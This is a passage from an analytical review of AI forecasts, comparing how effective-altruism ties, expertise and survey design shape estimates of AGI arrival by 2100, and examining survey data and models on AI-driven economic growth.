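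Even small chances of a catastrophe or a lasting halt to research can lower the overall probability noticeably. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that AI would arrive by 2100 if research continued undisturbed, but sees a 5% chance that a catastrophe comes first and, if none does, a 5% chance of a halt that lasts out the century. The overall probability is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2030 could still give that number, which is only six points above the 80% given by LEAP's experts, whose median date was 2050.

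## Whether ties to effective altruism and other communities shift the numbers

Cotra and Davidson wrote their reports at Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism (EA), and Lifland helped start a forecasting group that found some of its members through social connections. A reader might therefore suspect that the high probabilities for 2100 come mainly from one circle of people who read and trust each other. In several studies that recorded participants' ties to EA or recruited through it, forecasts of whether transformative AI arrives by 2100 differ only slightly with those ties, and not always in the expected direction, but views on how dangerous it would be differ very widely.

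### Samotsvety with and without its effective altruists

Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that Lifland started with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, published forecasts from eleven members on five questions about AI. Most members had very strong records on Good Judgment Open. Because recruiting through friends had skewed the group towards EA, Lifland calculated a separate figure for the five who had not been highly engaged in the movement before they joined. Most of those five had barely engaged with it, and one agreed with its aims but took no part.

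For each question, he removed the highest and lowest forecasts and took the geometric mean of the remaining odds. The last column of the table is a rough reconstruction for the other six members.

| Question | All eleven | Range | The five | The other six (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 45–99.5% | 86% | 76% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% | 77% | 69% |
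| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% | 26% | 38% |
| Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 25% | 3–91.5% | 14% | 38% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, if AGI comes by 2070 | 38% | 4–98% | 23% | 53% |

The five gave a higher probability of TAI by 2100, although they thought AGI less likely within 20 years and catastrophe much less likely. If EA ties inflated people's belief in TAI this century, the five should have given the lower probability for 2100.

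Comparing the first and third columns of percentages understates the differences because the eleven include the five. The reconstruction removes this overlap using log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. For TAI by 2100, the log odds are 1.45 for all eleven and 1.82 for the five, so the other six must average (11 × 1.45 − 5 × 1.82)/6, or about 1.14, which corresponds to 76%. This ignores the trimming, so the true figure could be several points away.

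Trimming also leaves only three forecasts in the smaller group. If all three were 86%, changing one to 70% would lower the pooled figure to about 82%, practically the same as for the whole group. The five-point difference is therefore weak evidence that people outside EA are more confident that transformative AI will arrive, and slightly better evidence that they aren't much less confident.

The five were hardly outsiders by then. Several had become more involved in EA since joining Samotsvety. Most members had at least read Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, though some had only skimmed it or watched a presentation. The group had also discussed the report section by section over several weekly meetings. The comparison therefore shows how much earlier involvement in EA mattered among people who had since heard the same arguments.

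The 81% for TAI is higher than the 73% for AGI mostly because it assumes no earlier catastrophe. The FTX Foundation, which had asked for the AGI forecasts, defined AGI much like TAI, roughly as AI that transforms the world as deeply as cheap, complete substitutes for human labour would. If members treated the two as the same event, the ratio of 73% to 81% implies a 10% chance that a catastrophe comes first. The five members' figures, 77% and 86%, also imply about 10%.

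In January 2023 eight members forecast AGI again, and Samotsvety (2023) printed each person's numbers. Their mean probability was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100, with individual forecasts for 2100 ranging from 67% to 93%. The 2022 forecast also included an 81% figure, but the match is a coincidence, because that figure was for TAI with catastrophes set aside, while the 2023 figure was for AGI with no such condition. The comparable 2022 figure is 73%.

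Part of that eight-point rise could come from a new definition of AGI. It now meant a system that could pass a Turing test in which judges try to tell it apart from a person who is more knowledgeable than 95% of the population and can consult experts. Forecasters were told to follow the spirit of this definition, because judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become enormously valuable.

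The members gave other reasons for the rise. They had spent more time on the question, including on whether they mostly heard arguments from one side, and had used the newest systems a good deal. Some still gave weight to simple base rates like Davidson's, but the group had moved towards imagining how each coming year might go, including the chance of a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. Two members declined to name a year by which AGI would be 90% likely, because they thought catastrophes might prevent it and put the probability that it ever arrives at 80–90%.

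Epoch AI requested Samotsvety's updated forecast for a literature review and rated it the best of the judgment-based forecasts covered. Among the models, it favoured Cotra's and Davidson's. Epoch's staff did not necessarily endorse any of the conclusions, but all three came from Open Philanthropy or Samotsvety, and Samotsvety's members refer to Epoch's staff as colleagues. Epoch's approval therefore adds little for a reader who already wonders whether this circle is too insular.

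### Worried and sceptical forecasters in 2023

The sequel to the XPT brought together people whose views were much further apart. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people read, forecast and argue with one another about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and other people in EA had recommended the eleven "concerned" experts. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts.

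| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Hours spent on the project | 31 | 80 |

"Powerful AI" meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. The organisers had picked people for their opposite views on AI's danger, so this study can't show whether EA ties cause those views. But the sceptics put the probability of powerful AI arriving this century two percentage points higher than the worried group did. If worry about AI usually came with greater confidence that powerful AI would arrive by then, the worried group should have given the higher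 probability.

Nearly all of the disagreement about catastrophe is therefore about what happens after powerful AI arrives. If a catastrophe requires powerful AI first, we can divide each group's chance of catastrophe by its chance of arrival:

Concerned: 20% / 88% ≈ 23%

Sceptical: 0.12% / 90% ≈ 0.13%

Swapping the two groups' arrival figures would raise the concerned group's estimate of overall risk from 20% to about 20.5% and leave the sceptics' at roughly 0.12%. The whole gap between the groups, a factor of about 170, comes from how much risk each sees if the AI arrives. These calculations are approximate because the figures are group medians.

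The two groups disagree about when displacement would happen, meaning when AI would have at least as much power relative to humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The sceptics gave a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 but a median date of 2450 for displacement, so they must expect roughly 350 years or more in which machines do most mental work better than people while people still decide what happens. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still require humans.

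The institute found that the groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing every last person would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and how well society would respond to warning signs. These disagreements came from different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group began from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. Neither starting point has much bearing on whether engineers will build the technology by 2100, so the groups could agree on that while disagreeing about almost everything that would follow.

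The definition of catastrophe also widened the gap. It covered extinction, or a collapse in which fewer than a million people survive or world output stays below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. It excluded a future in which AI takes control but most people survive under it. When the organisers included large falls in population or well-being and extended the horizon to a thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%.

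Eight weeks of argument barely changed anyone's estimate. Six concerned participants lowered theirs, but three of them gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments, which was the attention that policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4.

### EA ties in LEAP and the XPT

LEAP's organisers had a larger sample and defined EA affiliation broadly. Murphy and colleagues counted experts as affiliated if they or their employer had ever had funding ties to EA, if they endorsed the movement or called themselves adjacent to it, or if they worked on AI safety or other catastrophic risks. Even someone who studies AI safety and dislikes effective altruism would qualify. The organisers meant the definition to give an upper bound on affiliation.

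By this measure 14% of the experts on the original invitation list had EA ties, but 28% of those who responded did. If the respondents had all come from that list, people with ties would have been about 2.4 times as likely to take part as everyone else. But some of the difference may have arisen because the organisers later added names to the list and let people they had invited recommend others.

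To correct for this, Murphy and colleagues used raking, a standard polling method that adjusts how much each person's answer counts until the sample matches the target on several characteristics. This lowered the EA share to 12%, slightly below the target, and they saw no meaningful change in the aggregate results.

That sounds like evidence that people with and without EA ties gave similar forecasts, but the test is too weak to show it. Suppose those with ties give some event 90% on average and everyone else gives it 70%. The overall mean is:

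With 28% affiliated: 0.28 × 90 + 0.72 × 70 = 75.6%

With 12% affiliated: 0.12 × 90 + 0.88 × 70 = 72.4%

A 20-point disagreement between the groups has moved the mean by only 3.2 points. The median, which LEAP usually reports, might not move at all if many people give the same round number.

The published checks do not rule out real differences between experts with and without EA ties. Reweighting lowered the experts' median by more than 0.07 standard deviations on a quarter of the forecasts in the first wave, and by more than 0.09 in the third. The EA adjustment changed the EA share by only 16 percentage points. If it were the only cause, and means shifted as much as medians, a shift of 0.09 would require the two groups to differ by more than half a standard deviation. On other forecasts, the median stayed the same or rose.

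Besides adjusting for EA ties, the weighting raised the share of staff from the top AI laboratories from 8% of respondents to 16%, close to their 18% share of the target. If laboratory staff and people with EA ties both expect fast progress, giving more weight to laboratory staff and less to people with EA ties would partly cancel out. Publishing the two groups' medians side by side would be a much better test, and the organisers have the data to do it.

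The same arithmetic is more useful in the other direction. Suppose the 80% figure for AGI before 2100 from the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP were a weighted mean, and people with EA ties had 12% of the weight. Even if they were all certain of AGI by then, the remaining experts would have to average (80 − 12)/0.88, or about 77%. Removing the EA-affiliated panelists could therefore lower such a mean by less than three points, whatever they believe.

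In the XPT, the experts and superforecasters differed more in their ties to EA. About 42% of the experts had attended an EA meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the gap between their forecasts might be between people inside and outside EA. The median probability that Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists was 85% among the experts and about 75% among the superforecasters.

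Meetups can't plausibly account for the whole ten-point gap. The shares who had attended one differ by 33 percentage points, so to produce the gap alone, attendees would have to be about 30 points more confident than non-attendees. If the medians are treated as means, that works out to 72% for non-attendees and 103% for attendees. Because a probability can't exceed 100%, at least a little of the gap must have another source, and most of it does unless attendees were nearly certain. However, only 12 to 15 experts answered the question, and the proportion of them who had been to a meetup may not have been 42%.

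### Safety leaders, company staff and other groups

The earliest dates from any large group close to EA come from the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. In February 2026, 59 attendees agreed to make their survey answers public. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, and the latest answer was 2045. AGI meant AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone used it that way.

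All 59 thus gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2045. The average AI researcher in the 2023 survey reached 50% for the full automation of labour only after 2100. The summit's organisers exempted a tenth of jobs and asked their question more than two years after the survey, but those differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of some eighty years. Nobody at the summit had to give a probability for 2100, so a few attendees may still be unsure that AGI will arrive this century.

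They also gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. Even in this close-knit group, expected AGI dates explained little of the difference in risk estimates. People who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means a linear relationship with dates accounts for about 6% of the variation.

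Critics called the survey an echo chamber. The organisers had chosen invitees partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had circulated memos defending some of those ideas. One organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos. Researchers who worry mainly about AI's present harms, and who often doubt that AGI is close, rarely attend such events. The results are therefore a poor guide to expert opinion, though they show well what this circle believes.

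Metaculus is open to anyone, yet its users gave dates for AGI close to Samotsvety's. In 2023 Samotsvety used a definition of AGI based on a Metaculus question, and its members' median years averaged 2041. Metaculus users had 2040 for the site's harder version of AGI. The two groups were far apart on risk. When Samotsvety gave 25% to an AI takeover, Metaculus users put a related catastrophe at 2–2.5%. Lifland gave little weight to the Metaculus figure, guessing that fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI there had done anything equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Others joked that Metaculus can't penalize a wrong forecast once the world has ended. That might distort forecasts of extinction, but it would hardly affect forecasts of when AGI arrives.

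#### Anthropic's staff

In August 2026 Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff, and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 American adults. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. In a further survey in September, the public's share was 44%.

Staff and the public agreed far more about the present. About a quarter of each group thought that AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff thought it could do so in 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* argues that if privileged access to models were enough to explain the gap, the two groups should also disagree about what AI can do now, but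 they disagree mainly about how fast it will improve.

Neither group forecast 2100, but some respondents said that AI would never reach a given ability, which implies not by 2100. Depending on the task, 19–40% of the public said "never", compared with at most 2% of Anthropic's staff. The other 60–81% of the public didn't rule it out, and many of them may have been thinking of the next ten years.

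People who use AI regularly tend to expect more of it. Among Americans who regularly use it at work, 56% thought that by 2030 AI would manage at least seven of eight listed tasks, which ranged from routine email to a Nobel-level discovery. The share was 28% among people who had never used AI and 96% among Anthropic's staff. The gap between regular users and non-users is about two fifths of the gap between staff and non-users, though people who already think highly of AI are also more likely to start using it.

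IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查* points out that staff at the company also have bigger budgets for AI tools and try models before release, while far more of the public do manual or service work. Anthropic's researchers used people's answers to calculate implied growth in American output for 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff. The staff figure is above the 15% that defined TAI in the XPT's follow-up survey, although that threshold applied to the whole world.

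Anthropic sells AI, and its value depends on what investors expect AI to do, so its staff have a financial interest in believing these numbers. But they may equally have joined because they already believed them. Their views also don't represent the whole industry. In LEAP's first waves, industry experts, including 20 from five leading companies, gave forecasts similar to those of economists and academics.

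#### National security professionals

High expectations also appear in national security, a profession with few obvious links to Anthropic or EA. Most of the 111 practitioners and policymakers surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* expected AGI-like systems within a few years. More than half put the risk of losing control of AI and causing a catastrophe at or above the level they would accept.

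However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, supported the project behind this survey, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). People who already took the prospect of such AI seriously may also have been more willing to answer.

### Selection, time, deference and survey response

Four explanations could account for a community's unusual forecasts, and they have different implications for how far to trust them.

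The simplest explanation is selection, meaning that people who expect powerful AI are more likely to join a movement that worries about it. In that case, newcomers should hold unusual views before anyone has tried to persuade them. This happened at a public event on AI risk at Harvard, where Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Their median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI was already 50% before the event, well above the results of similar surveys of experts and the public.

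The event then raised the median to 70%, so exposure mattered as well. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of this risk for years. The estimates also concern danger, so we can't tell from them whether such an event would change a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

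Selection also occurs outside EA. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, attendees of AGI conferences gave earlier dates than the other groups.

A second possibility is that people in EA have thought about AI for longer. If so, outsiders who spend more time on the question should move towards the community's numbers. The sceptics in the 2023 study spent a median of 80 hours, more than twice as many as the concerned group, but their median probability of catastrophe rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that short readings did not significantly shift their beliefs. The sceptics in the 2023 study put the probability of AI's arrival at 90%, which left little disagreement on that question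 for time to explain. Samotsvety's rise from 73% to 81% fits this explanation better, but ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and the definition changed.

Deference would be more worrying. If many people copy their numbers from a few, a hundred forecasts may contain the information of three or four. Suppose n forecasters are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as informative as this many independent forecasts:

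n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For eleven forecasters with a correlation of 0.5, that is 11/6, or about 1.8.

If members of a community defer to one another, their forecasts should cluster and change together. There are signs of such deference. When Lifland ranked the AI risk forecasts he would defer to, he put individuals such as Cotra and Carlsmith at the top, above Samotsvety's aggregate. In the 2023 study, one of the most informative questions for both sides was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks this mostly reflects reasonable inference, since a change of mind among people whose reasoning you trust suggests they have learned something, but it could not rule out social pressure.

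However, the forecasts of Samotsvety's members varied widely, even though they had read the same report and discussed it together. They ranged from 45% to 99.5% on TAI by 2100 and from 3% to 91.5% on takeover. If the members had copied each other, their forecasts would have been closer. They may still share a way of framing the question, which can push everyone's forecast in the same direction without making the forecasts alike.

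Finally, a survey can have an EA tilt because people with EA ties are more willing to answer it. This would distort the group's number without changing anyone's mind, and correct weighting would remove the distortion. In LEAP, the EA share was twice its target, but the effect on a forecast of arrival by 2100 is limited to a few points because most of the panel has no such ties. Weighting could not help at the Summit on Existential Security, because there were no outsiders whose answers could be given more weight.

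### Objections and replies

Critics of EA forecasts often start with anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. The XPT's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly from EA sources, and four of the seven were 5%. The median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who saw the same list. One reading is that the experts were reluctant to move far from a familiar number, while the superforecasters noticed that the estimates came from people who talk to each other. But one participant thought the list had held estimates down, because nobody wanted to look more extreme than the most worried people on it. Both readings concern AI risk, and the list gives no reason to expect a particular probability that transformative AI will arrive.

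Another objection is that the movement discounts outside opinion. A reader asked Lifland what a survey of AI researchers would have to find for him to lower his forecast for AGI by 2100, barring catastrophe, from 80% to 70%. He said their answers would have to average about 25%, if they were reasonably consistent. Moving 10 points towards an average 55 points below his forecast implies that he gave the researchers' combined opinion a weight of about 18%.

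Lifland argued in his defence that researchers contradict themselves. They gave very different answers about HLMI and the full automation of labour, which suggested to him that few had thought hard about either. That describes the surveys fairly, although the sceptical answers are no less consistent with each other than the optimistic ones. His number hardly conflicts with theirs anyway, since the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI an almost 80% chance of arriving by 2100.

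Samotsvety's record is also disputed. The group itself warns that the record comes mostly from questions about politics and technology that resolve within a year. Lifland replied that he, Yagudin and Sempere had taken three of the top four places on a forecasting site where several superforecasters also competed. Other forecasters found this encouraging but wanted a contest on questions chosen in advance. The superforecasters' lower numbers are also open to doubt, because in the XPT they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks by more than the experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, so staying away from effective altruism doesn't by itself prevent a forecaster from making errors on this subject.

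## Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its economic effects

When a survey defines transformative AI by economic growth, each answer combines two forecasts: the chance that highly capable AI arrives, and the chance that it makes the economy grow that fast if it does. Let A stand for the arrival of AGI by 2100, and G for world growth above 15% in at least one year by then. With the vertical bar read as "given":

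P(G) = P(A) × P(G | A) + P(not A) × P(G | not A)

Hardly anyone expects rapid growth without AGI, so the forecast is roughly the chance that AGI arrives multiplied by the chance of rapid growth if it does.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews the arguments that AI could speed up growth about tenfold. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu gave this roughly even odds by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. Combining those odds with LEAP's 80% for AGI gives a 40% chance of such a speed-up (0.8 × 0.5). This figure is only rough, because LEAP's AGI need not do physical work and a tenfold speed-up is a higher bar than 15% growth.

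The XPT's superforecasters gave a probability of about 75% to AGI and about 3% to economic growth above 15%. If such growth requires AGI, these forecasts imply a 4% chance of it given AGI (3/75), and a lower chance if the growth could happen without AGI. The same division gives about 20% for the XPT's experts as a whole. Both figures come from group medians, so neither describes any one person's beliefs exactly. They also depend on what Bostrom would accept as AGI, which might be a fairly weak system.

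If the superforecasters became certain that AGI would arrive, their 3% forecast for growth would rise only to 4%. If they kept their 75% for AGI but adopted Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds on its effects, the forecast would rise to 37.5%. Once a forecaster gives AGI a 75% chance, any large disagreement about growth is almost entirely about AGI's economic effects.

### Growth forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress

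Karger and colleagues ran a survey from October 2025 to February 2026 with separate questions about AI's abilities and its economic effects. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours, and only about 3% of the experts contacted finished it. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. The organisers reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but this changed the results little.

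Participants divided 100% probability among slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. The scenarios are much like those in LEAP, and each describes what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it does almost all five-day freelance software jobs, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

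On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%, so they put 61.4% on moderate or rapid progress. Yet their median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year for both the five years to 2030 and the five years to 2050. Growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years.

The two answers fit together because most economists expected AI progress to make little difference to growth. For 2030, their median was 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives:

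0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

Even if the rapid scenario came true by 2030, the median economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. Superforecasters expected 4.0%, the public 4.5% and AI experts 5.3%. The median for economists and AI experts together was about 4%, which is how fast the American economy grew from 1951 to 1973. At 3.5% a year output doubles in 20 years, compared with 28 at 2.5%, so the economists still expected rapid AI progress to make the country much richer.

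The survey's respondents mainly cited slow adoption to explain their forecasts, pointing out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Many also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought mass unemployment or unrest could reduce growth if AI advanced quickly. The survey's designers suspect that the charts of past growth beside each question led some respondents to give forecasts too close to past rates.

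None of these forecasts goes past 2050. An economist who expects 3.5% growth in the late 2040s could still think it quite possible that growth will exceed 15% in some year by 2100, but the survey didn't include a question about this.

The groups' medians were also close compared with the spread within each group. For 2030 under rapid progress, the medians ranged from 3.3% to 3.7%, while the middle half of the economists' forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%. One superforecaster, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, gave rapid progress a 49% probability and forecast American growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. Twenty years of growth at that rate would make the economy about 258 times larger, whereas growth of 3.5% a year would about double it.

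### Splitting the variance

To find out what forecasters were disagreeing about, Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the law splits it into the spread inside scenarios and the spread between them. If Y is growth and S is the scenario:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

The first term is the average variance within a scenario, and the second is the variance of the scenarios' averages. Suppose two scenarios are equally likely, and growth is either 1% or 3% in one and either 3% or 5% in the other, again with equal chances. The variance within each scenario is 1. The scenarios average 2% and 4%, so the variance between them is also 1. The total is 2, which is the variance of the four outcomes 1, 3, 3 and 5.

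Karger and colleagues then split both terms again, this time into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters. They fitted a curve to each person's range for growth, worked out what it implied if progress was not rapid, and pooled the curves. The slow and moderate scenarios count as one in this calculation. The economists' results were:

| Source of variance in growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
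|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4 percentage points, of which 16.1 (98%) come from differing views on how AI will affect growth and almost none from differing views on how fast AI will progress. The AI experts, the superforecasters and the public showed the same pattern.

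The 0.3% is so small partly because of how little difference the average economist expected AI to make. Disagreement about the scenario adds to the variance in proportion to the square of the gap in growth between rapid progress and the rest. We can recover that gap from the published figures. The total variance for 2030 is 1.494², or 2.23, and the two scenario rows make up about 5.1% of it, or 0.114. With a 14% chance of rapid progress:

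0.114 ≈ 0.14 × 0.86 × gap²

The gap is therefore about one percentage point. If economists had expected rapid AI to add ten points to growth, with the same spread of opinion about whether it would come, disagreement about the scenario would have contributed about a hundred times as much. That would be about 30 on the table's scale, nearly twice the 16.1 for disagreement about effects. The economists' disagreement about AI progress thus has little effect on their growth forecasts because, on average, they expect AI progress to add little to growth. Among people who expect it to add an enormous amount, the same disagreement would be the main source of differences in growth forecasts.

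The method is also poorly suited to studying explosive growth, because it treats a forecast of 32% annual growth the same as one of 10%. The researchers capped forecasts at 10% to keep a few extreme ones from dominating the variance.

Some of the disagreement about economic effects may be disagreement about AI, because two people can imagine different systems when they read the same scenario. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, since participants who departed from the text mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. But anyone who assumed slower robotics had set aside part of the rapid scenario, which may have lowered their growth forecast. Merging the slow and moderate scenarios matters less, because median growth differs by only 0.6 points between them. Even the widest possible disagreement about which was likelier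 would account for about 4% of the total variance.

A much smaller study found a similar pattern. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight people experienced in AI forecasting or research and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups assumed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. The groups remained far apart on extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18%, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%, and assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap. The experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, while the superforecasters were split on this, so here too the groups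 may have been imagining different kinds of AI.

#### Uncertainty and disagreement in LEAP

In LEAP, Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the overall variation to disagreement between experts, but the figure depends on the subject. It is 47% for the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars will make in 2030, and 59% for the share of new drug sales that year that will come from drugs discovered with AI.

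Disagreement makes up much less of the variance in the economists' growth forecasts, about 16% for 2030. A likely reason is that economists have decades of growth figures to start from, while AI-discovered drugs have almost no sales history. The panels and methods also differ. LEAP's 51% mixes the two kinds of disagreement that Karger and colleagues tried to separate, because a forecast of driverless trips depends both on how well the cars drive and on how quickly cities and passengers accept them.

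### Why Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion

The economist Tom Cunningham argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt it or how well its work can replace people's. His *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compares 14 published forecasts. In twelve, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to yearly growth. In the other two, growth reaches 18% and 30% a year.

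The forecasts assume very different AI. Goldman Sachs, which expects AI to add 1.5 points, left out outdoor and physical work and limited AI to tasks no harder than level 4 on a seven-point scale. The 18% comes from a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do every task within 20 years. A Goldman Sachs economist who believed that machines would soon do everything would have to publish a very different number, even using the same economic theory.

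The findings of Cunningham and of Karger and colleagues can therefore both be right. Cunningham compared models that make different assumptions about AI, while Karger and colleagues asked people to make the same assumptions about AI and found that they still disagreed. But the AI experts' 5.3% under rapid progress is well below 18%. People who expect explosive growth must either imagine AI well beyond the rapid scenario or disagree with most of the sample about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not include the people in the industry with the most extreme expectations.

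### The case for explosive growth

In the argument for explosive growth, the supply of workers limits how fast an economy can grow. The economy can build more factories, but the number of workers grows slowly, so each new machine eventually adds less output. If machines can do the workers' jobs too, the economy can expand everything it needs for production at once.

Suppose machines can do all work, and a machine takes v years to produce goods worth as much as it cost to build. If the economy spends a share s of its output on new machines and nothing wears out, output grows by s/v a year. If a quarter of output goes into machines, growth is 25% a year when a machine earns back its cost in one year, but only 5% when it takes five. Full automation therefore leads to fast growth only if the machines are also cheap compared with what they produce.

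Erdil and Besiroglu identify three things that could drive such growth. First, the AI workforce could expand very fast. Second, a larger AI workforce could bring increasing returns, meaning that doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. This can happen because more workers include more researchers, whose discoveries make every machine more productive and so shorten v. Third, automating many tasks within a few years would produce a large one-off rise in output, which could be enough to push growth past 15% in a single year.

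They also considered nine objections, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They concluded that none decisively rules out explosive growth, but that nobody should be highly confident that it will happen. It is unclear how strictly governments would regulate AI, how quickly the economy could obtain enough land, energy and equipment, and how valuable superhuman abilities would be.

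Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model combines several of these mechanisms. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho describe it as an attempt to bridge the gap between economists and people who work on AI. With its default settings, world economic growth is 12% a year when machines do 40% of tasks, and reaches 30% by 2035. Investment in computing can exceed a tenth of world output. Erdil, the GATE paper's lead author, doesn't expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, and says the model may be wrong.

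### Bottleneck tasks

Many growth economists accept that full automation could cause explosive growth, but doubt that the last tasks will be automated quickly. They call these tasks weak links because they limit total output, however productive the other tasks become. For example, computers can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert (Jones 2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*).

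*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a formula for the resulting limit on AI research. If L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, then even with unlimited computing power the most research the economy can produce is:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, more of one task can't make up for any loss of another, just as extra wheels can't replace a car's missing engine. The formula accounts for people moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones.

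The same arithmetic applies to a whole economy made up of such tasks. This table shows how many times larger output could become than with no automation:

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

If σ is 0, an economy in which machines do half of all tasks perfectly and for free is only twice as rich. Spread over twenty years, that doubling adds about 3.5% a year to growth. Automating the last few tasks matters far more than automating the first half, since going from 90% of tasks to 99% raises the limit on output tenfold.

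Under the formula, the share of tasks that only people can do must shrink by about 13% a year at σ = 0, or about 7% a year at σ = 0.5, for the limit to rise by 15% a year. But growth has to be that fast for only one year to pass the XPT's threshold. Raising the automated share from 50% to 57% within a year would lift the limit by 16%, although actual output would rise as much only if firms could build and use the machines that quickly.

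#### How long the last tasks might take

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used American history to estimate how much weak links matter. Within individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of people, so productivity at a task grows faster once it moves from people to machines. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes about half of past economic growth to automation.

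Even so, their projections are mostly slow. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites the paper's projections that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Someone who trusted the latter projection could be certain of AGI this century and still give growth above 15% a very low probability.

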